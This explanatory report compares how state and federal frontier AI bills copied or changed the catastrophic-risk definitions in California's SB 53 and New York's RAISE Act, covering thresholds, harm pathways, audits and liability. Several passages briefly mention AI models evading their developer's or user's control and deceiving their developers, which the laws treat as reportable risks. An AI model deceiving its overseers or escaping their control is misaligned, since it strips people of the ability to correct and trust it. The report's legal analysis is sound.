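# How California's and New York's Definitions of Catastrophic AI Harm Spread to Other State and Federal Bills

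## The California and New York definitions

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first in the United States on September 29, 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the second, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), on December 19, 2025, and an amended version three months later. In their current form, both laws cover developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

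Such a company must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces the dangers of its models. It must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The company writes its own framework and must follow it, but neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach.

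Both laws define the harm they cover, because a duty to report on "risk" alone would also include deepfakes, biased decisions, privacy violations and job losses, all of which AI models can contribute to. Most of the laws' duties refer back to that definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis written for a hearing that September, treats the choice of harms as the first matter to settle.

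### SB 53's definition, part by part

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a harm above a set size, to which a frontier developer "will materially contribute" by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

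An event meets the severity threshold if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if property losses and damage exceed $1 billion. Fifty-one serious injuries are enough, even if nobody dies. Property includes intangible property, but a separate section excludes a fall in the value of equity. Without that section, a drop in a large company's share price after an AI accident might have met the threshold by itself.

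The law defines a risk rather than an event, so the duties apply even if nobody has died. The California Legislature did not define "material" or specify how probable the harm must be, so it is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 51 deaths qualifies. In practice, the developer decides first, because its framework must describe the thresholds it uses to determine whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties, may later disagree.

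"Materially contribute" describes the required causal link between the model and the harm. The model need not be the main cause, and a human criminal may be the one who directly harms the victims. The law also does not define how much contribution is material.

The single-incident rule is narrower than the wording legislators were considering two months before enactment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a July 16 hearing, sets out a version of the bill that counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose an AI agent, acting alone, defrauds 100,000 people of $15,000 each, for a total of $1.5 billion. The frauds would easily count as one scheme under the July wording, but under the enacted wording someone would have to persuade a court that they were all one incident, which looks much harder.

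The three things a model can do, or harm pathways, are these:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or its user.

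The weapons pathway covers a model that helps a person, but the crime pathway covers only a model acting on its own. This leaves a sizeable gap for cyberattacks. If a gang has a model write its malware but directs each attack itself, the crime pathway does not apply, even if the damage runs to billions of dollars. The July draft would have covered the gang because its list included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The control pathway does not require a crime, although the severity threshold still applies to it.

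To explain the choice of these three pathways, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew on a report by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of academics and policy experts that Newsom had convened. The panel advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what earlier technology such as search engines already made possible. The committee argued that each pathway describes something that used to take an expert. A search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can pull the information together and guide the person through manufacture. The committee also cited malware, since a model can write the code as well as find vulnerabilities autonomously. That argument supports a wider cyberattack pathway than the one in the bill, because a model that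 writes malware under human direction also replaces an expert.

Marginal risk also explains the most important of the three exclusions. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose AI model). This exclusion covers a chatbot that repeats a dangerous procedure from a textbook, but not one that repeats a procedure available only from other chatbots. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This last exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models are one component of a larger product.

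The definition also covers only frontier models, so a model trained with less computing power falls outside it, no matter how much it could help someone make a weapon. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations raised a related objection in a letter quoted in the committee's September analysis. They argued that the bill should be based on the model's risk rather than the developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build powerful systems. Legislators partly conceded this in the law's findings, where they acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer each year. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic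 risk, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion stay in place until the legislature changes them.

SB 53 contains the definition twice. The second copy is in the Labor Code, as part of the protections for employees who warn about catastrophic risks, and it replaces "frontier model" with the broader term "foundation model". The same trade groups complained that the whistleblower standard, a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, was too subjective for companies to know when it applied. Their complaint had some merit because the definition leaves "material" undefined.

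SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what a developer must cover in its safety framework, in the risk summaries in each model report, and in the summaries it sends to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not prohibit releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

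The duty to report incidents depends only partly on the definition of catastrophic risk. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them refer to catastrophic risk, covering harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The other two are tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and loss of control of a model. These two count if they cause even one death or bodily injury, so a developer may have to report an accident far too small to meet the definition's severity threshold.

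### Critical harm in the RAISE Act of June 2025

New York's bill began with a different definition, that of "critical harm". Both bills grew out of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Newsom vetoed that September and that also inspired the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). The New York version passed the State Senate on June 12, 2025, as its sponsor Gounardes (2025) announced in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) sets the threshold at harm to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, though some summaries give it as "more than 100" people.

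| Part of the definition | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 in draft, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted; RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion, to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion, to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion, to property |
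| Single-incident rule | None | Incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Causal link | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" | "Materially contribute" |
| Weapons pathway | Creation or use of the weapon | Expert-level assistance | Expert-level assistance |
| Crime pathway | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, without meaningful human intervention | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention; any cyberattack or help with one | Murder, assault, extortion, theft or a cyberattack, without meaningful human oversight |
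| Evading control | Not a pathway | Pathway | Pathway |
| Exclusions | None of California's three | None | Three, plus lost share value |

In mid-2025, the two states had nearly the same casualty figure. Only California later changed its figure, lowering it from 100 to 50. The committee's September analysis lists the summer amendments that narrowed SB 53, but does not include the lower threshold because it widened the bill.

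In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, judged California's definition of risk to be broader. It is broader on the casualty figure and evasion of control, but New York's was broader in two other ways. New York had no single-incident rule, so the 100,000 frauds could have counted together. Its crime pathway also covered any offence with the required state of mind, while California's names four crimes and cyberattacks.

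The RAISE Act also had a clause that California's law lacks. If a person used a model to do harm, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. Gluck read this as a heightened threshold for liability.

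New York's careful test of causation makes sense because the June 2025 RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying any frontier model when doing so carried an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or ask a court for an injunction. A company that read the definition too narrowly could therefore have released a prohibited model, whereas the same mistake under SB 53 means leaving something out of a report.

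### New York adopts California's text

None of this took effect. Hochul opened negotiations over the bill by proposing a complete rewrite that copied SB 53 almost verbatim, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the original text on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the replacement on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. It will take effect on January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53 did.

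The replacement is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's word for word, except that it spells out numbers and uses different list markers. It has the same three pathways, three exclusions, single-incident rule and section on lost share value. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, also describes the term as copied from California.

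The sponsors did win changes to other parts of the bill. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. A reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72-hour period. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" risks, where SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules. Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's other sponsor, told City & State New York that the result proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". But the definition of the harm stayed exactly as California had written it.

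This was the first time California's definition spread to another state, and its effect on New York's law was mixed. Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50 and adding evasion of control as a pathway broadened the definition, while the single-incident rule, the exclusions and the shorter list of crimes narrowed it. The consequences for developers shrank much more clearly, as the ban on deployment disappeared and the maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The clause on human wrongdoers was also removed, although a developer may still argue in its defence that someone else was responsible for the harm.

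Hochul presented matching California as a goal in itself. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her calling the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states." A developer that operates in both states can use one assessment of catastrophic risk for both regulators, even if the deadlines and forms differ.

### Preemption, and four questions for later texts

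Congress could still displace both laws through preemption. A valid federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also expressly bar states from legislating on a subject altogether. A definition of harm can set the scope of such a bar. SB 53 already uses its definition this way, preempting local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If a federal statute applied the same clause to the states, they could no longer regulate any harm within its definition, so a broader definition would block more state regulation.

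Federal preemption was already a possibility when New York acted. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Donald Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez et al., *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt such laws by statute. Cooley advised companies that both laws would stand until Congress or the courts acted. SB 53 yields to any federal law that preempts it.

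Later texts, from Illinois's SB 315 to the FRONTIER Act in Congress, can take over California's definition whole, in part or not at all. Four questions apply to each of them:

1. Does it keep the numbers, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage?
2. Does it keep the three harm pathways, and the rule that the harm must come from a single incident?
3. Does it keep the exclusions, including the one for lost share value?
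4. What duty or power does the definition trigger? It may be a duty to publish a report, as in SB 53, or to hold back a model, as in the RAISE Act of June 2025. In a federal bill it may also mark out what the states can no longer regulate.

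## Illinois: the third law and its rival bills

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the third state frontier AI law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It uses California's definition of catastrophic AI harm, which New York had also adopted. Another bill before Illinois legislators that spring, supported by OpenAI, would have used New York's recently abandoned "critical harm" definition to protect developers from lawsuits. SB 315 also requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year, starting in 2028, to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires.

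### SB 315 against SB 53, clause by clause

The three state laws share "nearly identical definitions", according to *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a newsletter from the government relations firm MultiState. Their definitions of catastrophic risk differ only in typography. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats SB 53's definition in the same words and order.

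| Part of the definition | Difference in SB 315 |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk; material contribution | None |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | None |
| More than $1 billion in property damage | Numerals only, where SB 53 also spells out the amount |
| Single-incident rule | None |
| Three harm pathways | (1) to (3) instead of (A) to (C); small initial letters; semicolons instead of full stops; "or" before the last item |
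| Three exclusions | The same changes; SB 53 also numbers the exclusions as a separate paragraph |
| Lost share value | Same rule, placed in the section on penalties |

None of this changes the meaning. Illinois also copied California's four kinds of critical safety incident word for word. Press accounts were less precise. NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues"* (2026) listed "major infrastructure threats" among the bill's catastrophic risks, but the bill's definition has no such category. An attack on a power grid counts only if it happens in one of the three ways California lists, for example if the model carries out the cyberattack on its own.

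Illinois changed some of the terms on which the definition depends. California's "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power. Illinois dropped the reference to intention, so a company partway through a training run has slightly more room to argue that the law does not cover it yet. Illinois also added "researching" to the purposes for which a developer can share a model without deploying it. This hardly affects the definition of catastrophic risk, because that definition covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. Illinois takes its meaning of "artificial intelligence" from the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, while California wrote its own. Any model trained with 10^26 operations would presumably qualify under both.

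The gap is wider for whistleblowers, because SB 315 lacks an equivalent of SB 53's second definition, which covers foundation models of any size. An engineer who warns that a smaller model could help someone build a weapon therefore has weaker protection under SB 315 than under SB 53, although Illinois's general Whistleblower Act may still apply.

The definition of catastrophic risk also matters less for local rules in Illinois than in California. California bars only local rules on catastrophic risk, while the Illinois General Assembly reserved all regulation of frontier models to the state. A Chicago ordinance on biased answers from a frontier model would probably be invalid, even though bias is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

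### The bills Illinois passed over

Illinois legislators had tried their own definition of catastrophic harm before SB 315 used California's wording. A 2025 bill in the Illinois General Assembly defined "critical risk" as a "foreseeable and non-trivial" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Representative Daniel Didech's February 2025 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), required a yearly outside audit. It was a precedent for the audit requirement in SB 315, which Didech later sponsored in the House.

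On February 3, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed SB 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, a title SB 315 later shared. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), the bill was similar to California's. Large frontier developers would have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and reported critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency. A state department would have reviewed the definitions, and a consortium would have planned a public computing resource called ILCompute, the counterpart of California's CalCompute. The synopsis does not mention a casualty figure or an audit. Under a similar House bill, described in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), developers would have reported incidents to the attorney general instead.

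Two other bills divided Anthropic and OpenAI. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic supported SB 3261 and opposed SB 3444, which OpenAI supported.

SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, used California's definition with one small change. It dropped "any of" from SB 53's phrase "doing any of the following" and from the introduction to the exclusions. Because "or" still joined the items, a model would have needed to do only one of them to meet that part of the definition.

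SB 3261 made a bigger change to what the definition triggered. It would have prohibited a large frontier developer from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so would pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk". New York had dropped a similar ban months earlier. SB 3261's ban would have used California's lower casualty threshold, making it stricter on that point than the RAISE Act of June 2025. The bill would also have required annual audits and added separate duties for companies whose chatbots children use.

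### SB 3444: the definition as a shield

Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defined "critical harm" almost the same way as New York's RAISE Act of June 2025, with the same threshold of 100 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. It made two small changes: it counted damage to rights in property, where New York's act had also mentioned money, and its provision on crimes covered offences of ordinary negligence as well as gross negligence.

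New York had used this definition to determine when a developer must hold back a model, but SB 3444 used it to limit developers' liability. A developer would not be liable for critical harm unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before releasing the model.

This reversed the effect of the thresholds, because raising the casualty number reduces developers' duties in a reporting law but would have reduced their immunity in SB 3444. Suppose a negligent developer's model helped someone kill 99 people with a nerve agent, with no other injuries and little property damage. The families could still have sued, but if one more person had died, the bill would have protected the developer. Lowering the threshold to California's level would have extended that protection to smaller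 disasters.

The bill also helped developers by following New York in not requiring the harm to come from a single incident. If an AI agent defrauded 100,000 people of $15,000 each, the combined losses could have given its developer immunity, provided a court treated the stolen money as property.

Companies could also qualify by agreeing to the safety requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act, or by giving a federal agency access to their models for evaluation. The bill accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework as well, so a developer could have argued that complying with SB 53 was enough. The whole act would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

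Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically does not affect its liability for highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", since developers would receive near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement. That criticism seems right, because the main condition for immunity was that developers follow a protocol they had written themselves. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI Project, citing a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. But the question, as Wisor described it, left out the bill's conditions, so the poll is weaker evidence of opinion on SB 3444 itself.

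OpenAI defended SB 3444 as a way to reduce serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified that inconsistent state rules could "create friction without meaningfully improving safety", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. This is an argument for matching laws, but SB 3444 defined catastrophic risk differently from California and New York, which shared a definition by April 2026.

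| | SB 315 | SB 3261 | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
| Single-incident rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evading control | Pathway | Pathway | Not a pathway |
| California's exclusions | All | All | None |
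| Main legal effect | Disclosure and audits | Disclosure, audits and a ban on unreasonable risk | Immunity from liability |
| Company support | OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |

SB 3312 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that SB 3444 did too. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) lists no vote on SB 3261, and the last action it records is an extension of the bill's deadline to May 22. Senators revived SB 315 after it had been in Assignments for more than a year, so going back to that committee does not always kill a bill.

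### How SB 315 passed

SB 315 began as an unrelated bill. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* records that when Senator Don Harmon filed it in January 2025, it made only technical changes to a predatory lending law. Illinois legislators often keep such shell bills in reserve to insert new text late in a session. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the entire text. Two days later, Senate Democrats presented the bill as part of a package of eight AI bills. The Senate passed it 52-5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110-0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

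Several groups shaped the bill in that time. Capitol News Illinois reported that the amendments came from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The changes moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028, described who could carry out an audit, and required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees. OpenAI also took part, and in a Daily Herald opinion piece it thanked policymakers for the chance to engage "as the bill took shape".

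The amendments also clarified that SB 315 creates no new right to sue, so victims cannot sue a company for breaking the act. They can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, because the act leaves existing rights and remedies in place. This makes SB 315 close to the opposite of SB 3444. Cunningham became a chief co-sponsor on the day of the House vote.

Opponents objected mainly to the audits and to which companies the bill covered. None of the objections in the Capitol News Illinois story concerned the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, said the audits would force startups to spend scarce capital on lawyers. But the audits apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kudon replied that $500 million would not be much money as the industry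 grew. He may be right, but a company with that much revenue can afford an auditor.

Kudon had a better point about small companies that adapt other firms' models. Under SB 315, the computing power used to train a model includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A startup that fine-tunes a very large open model could therefore count as a frontier developer. It would have to report incidents to the state and publish basic information about its model, but it would not need an audit. Illinois copied the sentence that causes this problem from California's law, along with the definition.

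SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's law. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The delay probably matters little for the framework, since the same companies have had to publish one in California since January 2026.

From 2027, SB 315 also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. This is SB 315's closest provision to SB 3261's ban, but a developer can meet it by filing the statement and paying a fee, and may then release a model no matter how much catastrophic risk it poses.

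### Reverse federalism

The three laws match partly because of a lobbying strategy that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls "reverse federalism". The day before the Illinois Senate voted, the Politico article *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) quoted Lehane as wanting big states to "come together and mirror each other". Their matching laws would then amount to a national standard in practice.

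After Pritzker signed the bill, Lehane (2026) set out the rest of the plan in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Under the plan, Congress should find it easier to write the large states' approach into federal law once those states have aligned. Lehane still wants states to experiment with youth protection, electricity and AI education, but wants them to agree on frontier safety, and warns that extra provisions risk "policy creep".

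Lehane lists three core elements for states to share: a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. Only Illinois requires the audits. The list omits the definition of catastrophic risk, the part the states have matched most exactly. Kudon complained in committee that the audit requirement broke with the plan for three states to follow the same framework, while OpenAI said Illinois had strengthened the common model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Politico that OpenAI's support for a bill with mandatory audits was a pleasant surprise.

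Lehane also argues that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because the federal government is better equipped to do so. That argument is hard to reconcile with a state definition whose first pathway to harm is help with weapons of mass destruction. The two are compatible only if states use the definition to make companies disclose risks and leave model testing to federal experts. A ban like SB 3261's would conflict with Lehane's argument because the state would have to judge whether a model's risk was unreasonable.

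Illinois politicians gave a different reason for acting. Cunningham said the state "cannot afford to wait for Washington to act", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Senate Democrats at the Artificial Intelligence safety and privacy press conference*. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker, when signing the bill, said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation and blamed special interests for their failure. OpenAI sees matching state laws as a route to a single federal rule, and a state that later went further would be a problem for it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois he worried that modest standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm".

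*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that California, New York and Illinois have established a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate their models in those states as well as nationwide.

Under SB 315, the state's emergency management agency must designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the Illinois ones, but only if those rules are at least as demanding on incident reports, address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and require equivalent audits. A federal law with a much narrower definition of catastrophic risk might not qualify. Congress could still preempt SB 315, but otherwise a weaker federal law would not release developers from their duties in Illinois.

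### What an auditor has to decide

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit "a significant new obligation with no analog in California or New York law". A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to conduct it every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents but can restrict copying and note-taking to protect its secrets.

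The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act. That section covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on false or misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every critical safety incident to the state.

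An auditor can do much of this work without deciding what catastrophic risk means. If a developer promises in its framework to test for biological weapons assistance before every release, the auditor can look for the test results. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". On that reading, the developer interprets the definition when it writes its framework, and the auditor only checks whether the developer followed that framework.

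But the auditor still needs the statutory definition. A framework must explain how the company identifies models that could pose a catastrophic risk. If it covers weapons and cyberattacks but omits models that evade control, the auditor needs the definition to notice the omission. The auditor also needs it when reviewing the summaries of internal risks, to tell which of the company's assessments concerned catastrophic risk.

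Public statements are harder to judge. Suppose a developer announces that its new model poses no catastrophic risk. Its own tests suggest that the model, acting alone, might steal $2 billion through thousands of small thefts, but the company treats each theft as a separate incident. To decide whether the announcement was misleading, the auditor has to interpret the single-incident rule. The law makes this slightly easier by allowing good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. The auditor can then ask whether the company's reading was reasonable without settling whether it was correct.

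Ninia Linero, representing the trade association TechNet, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or clear regulatory guidance. The objection is fair. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which also relies on disclosure, but financial auditors have detailed accounting rules. SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and these do not define how likely 51 deaths must be before the risk is "material". MultiState notes that the AI safety community has about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

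Until such standards exist, auditors may well defer to the companies. A developer cannot make payment depend on the result, but it chooses its auditor and can choose another the following year. SB 3261 would have required auditors to identify any part of a developer's plan too unclear to audit, and to say whether the company's statements might be false or misleading. SB 315 requires them to describe material deviations and recommend improvements, but not to list vague passages.

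An auditor's reading of the definition does not bind the attorney general or a court. An unfavorable audit carries no penalty by itself, but the violations it reveals can bring penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. California and New York use the same wording, so officials there will be able to read how an outside auditor applied it, possibly before any court has.

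## Bills in Michigan, Massachusetts, Utah and other states

Legislators in at least four more states (Michigan, Massachusetts, Utah and Minnesota) introduced frontier AI bills in 2025 or 2026. None appears to have become law by early December 2026. Massachusetts came closest when its Senate passed a bill containing California's definition with one small change to the numbers.

Frontier bills make up a small share of state AI legislation. States have introduced "hundreds" of AI bills in the past few years, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper compares only six state frontier bills, including the vetoed SB 1047 from 2024. Adding the other Illinois bills, those in Utah and Minnesota, and the separate versions in New York and Massachusetts brings the total since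 January 2025 to about 15 bills from seven states, six of them from Illinois. A fuller search might find more, but most state AI bills would still be about other subjects.

CSIS's summary of the thresholds in these bills, "more than 50–100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damages", makes the definitions look narrower than they are. In Michigan and Massachusetts, as in California, serious injuries count as well as deaths, and either the casualties or the damage alone is enough to meet the threshold.

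### Michigan's HB 4668

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's bill on June 24, 2025, twelve days after the RAISE Act passed the New York Senate and three months before SB 53 became law. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) defines "critical risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a foundation model will lead to one of two outcomes because a large developer built, stored or deployed it. Either more than 100 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to rights in money or property exceeds $1 billion. The harm must come about through "an incident" of a listed kind:

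- Someone creates and releases a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A model conducts a cyberattack or assists in one.
- A model, with limited human intervention, does something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

The fourth item on the list limits the other three. Harm that another person inflicts counts only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it.

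Michigan's bill is broader than California's definition in some respects. It would cover a gang that has a model write its malware but directs each attack itself, which falls outside SB 53's crime pathway. Michigan's weapons item is narrower because it requires both creation and release. A model that helped terrorists release a nerve agent stolen from a military stockpile could satisfy California's wording ("creation or release") but not Michigan's. Michigan's bill also has no pathway for a model that evades control, although a developer would have to explain how its tests account for that possibility.

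Lightner's bill has none of California's three exclusions. Its limit on harm by other people would still exclude some of the same cases, since a chatbot that repeats a procedure from a textbook has probably not made an attack substantially easier.

The definition resembles both the RAISE Act and the version of SB 53 that California legislators considered that July.

| Michigan HB 4668, June 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 in draft, July 2025 |
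|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| More than 100 people | 100 or more | More than 100 |
| More than $1 billion, to rights in money or property | At least $1 billion, to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion, to rights in money or property |
| Cyberattack that a model conducts or assists | Not a separate pathway | Cyberattack that a model conducts or assists |
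| Crime with limited human intervention | Crime without meaningful human intervention | Crime with limited human intervention |
| Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies |

Like Michigan's bill, New York's RAISE Act limited when harm caused by another person counted against the developer, but its test was stricter. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) called the New York bill "similar legislation".

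The Michigan bill was probably not based directly on either the July draft of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The July draft came too late. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, wrote on July 10 that State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, had proposed its new transparency rules that week. That was about two weeks after Lightner introduced the Michigan bill. An earlier version of SB 53 could still have been a source. The RAISE Act came early enough, but it was built around a harm rather than a risk, and Michigan's numbers and wording on cyberattacks are closer to California's.

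The Michigan bill most closely resembles Daniel Didech's Illinois bill of February 2025, which also used the term "critical risk", set the same thresholds and required a yearly outside audit. CSIS notes that both bills also had a test based on whether a developer had spent $100 million on computing over the previous year. All these bills most likely drew on wording circulating among sponsors and advocacy groups in early 2025. CSIS reports that key state legislators coordinated and that many of the same civil society organizations worked on several of the bills.

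Lightner's bill sets its thresholds by spending rather than computing operations. It covers a developer that has spent at least $5 million on the computing power for one model and at least $100 million on its models in the past 12 months. CSIS suggests that the thresholds were meant to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million. They would also partly address the trade groups' complaint about SB 53, that cheap models can be powerful, but only for developers that spend heavily overall.

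In Michigan, the definition mainly determines which risks company documents must cover. A large developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol for managing critical risks, report on those risks every 90 days and hire an auditor every year. It could not punish an employee for warning the authorities about a critical risk. Each violation of the publication and audit rules could cost up to $1 million, but the fine for retaliating against a whistleblower would be $500.

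Phillips-Robins and Singer write that the bill has no deployment restrictions. But it would let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction if a developer's activities "present an imminent critical risk", which could have a similar effect. The RAISE Act's ban applied whenever the risk was unreasonable, whereas here the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, a term the bill does not define.

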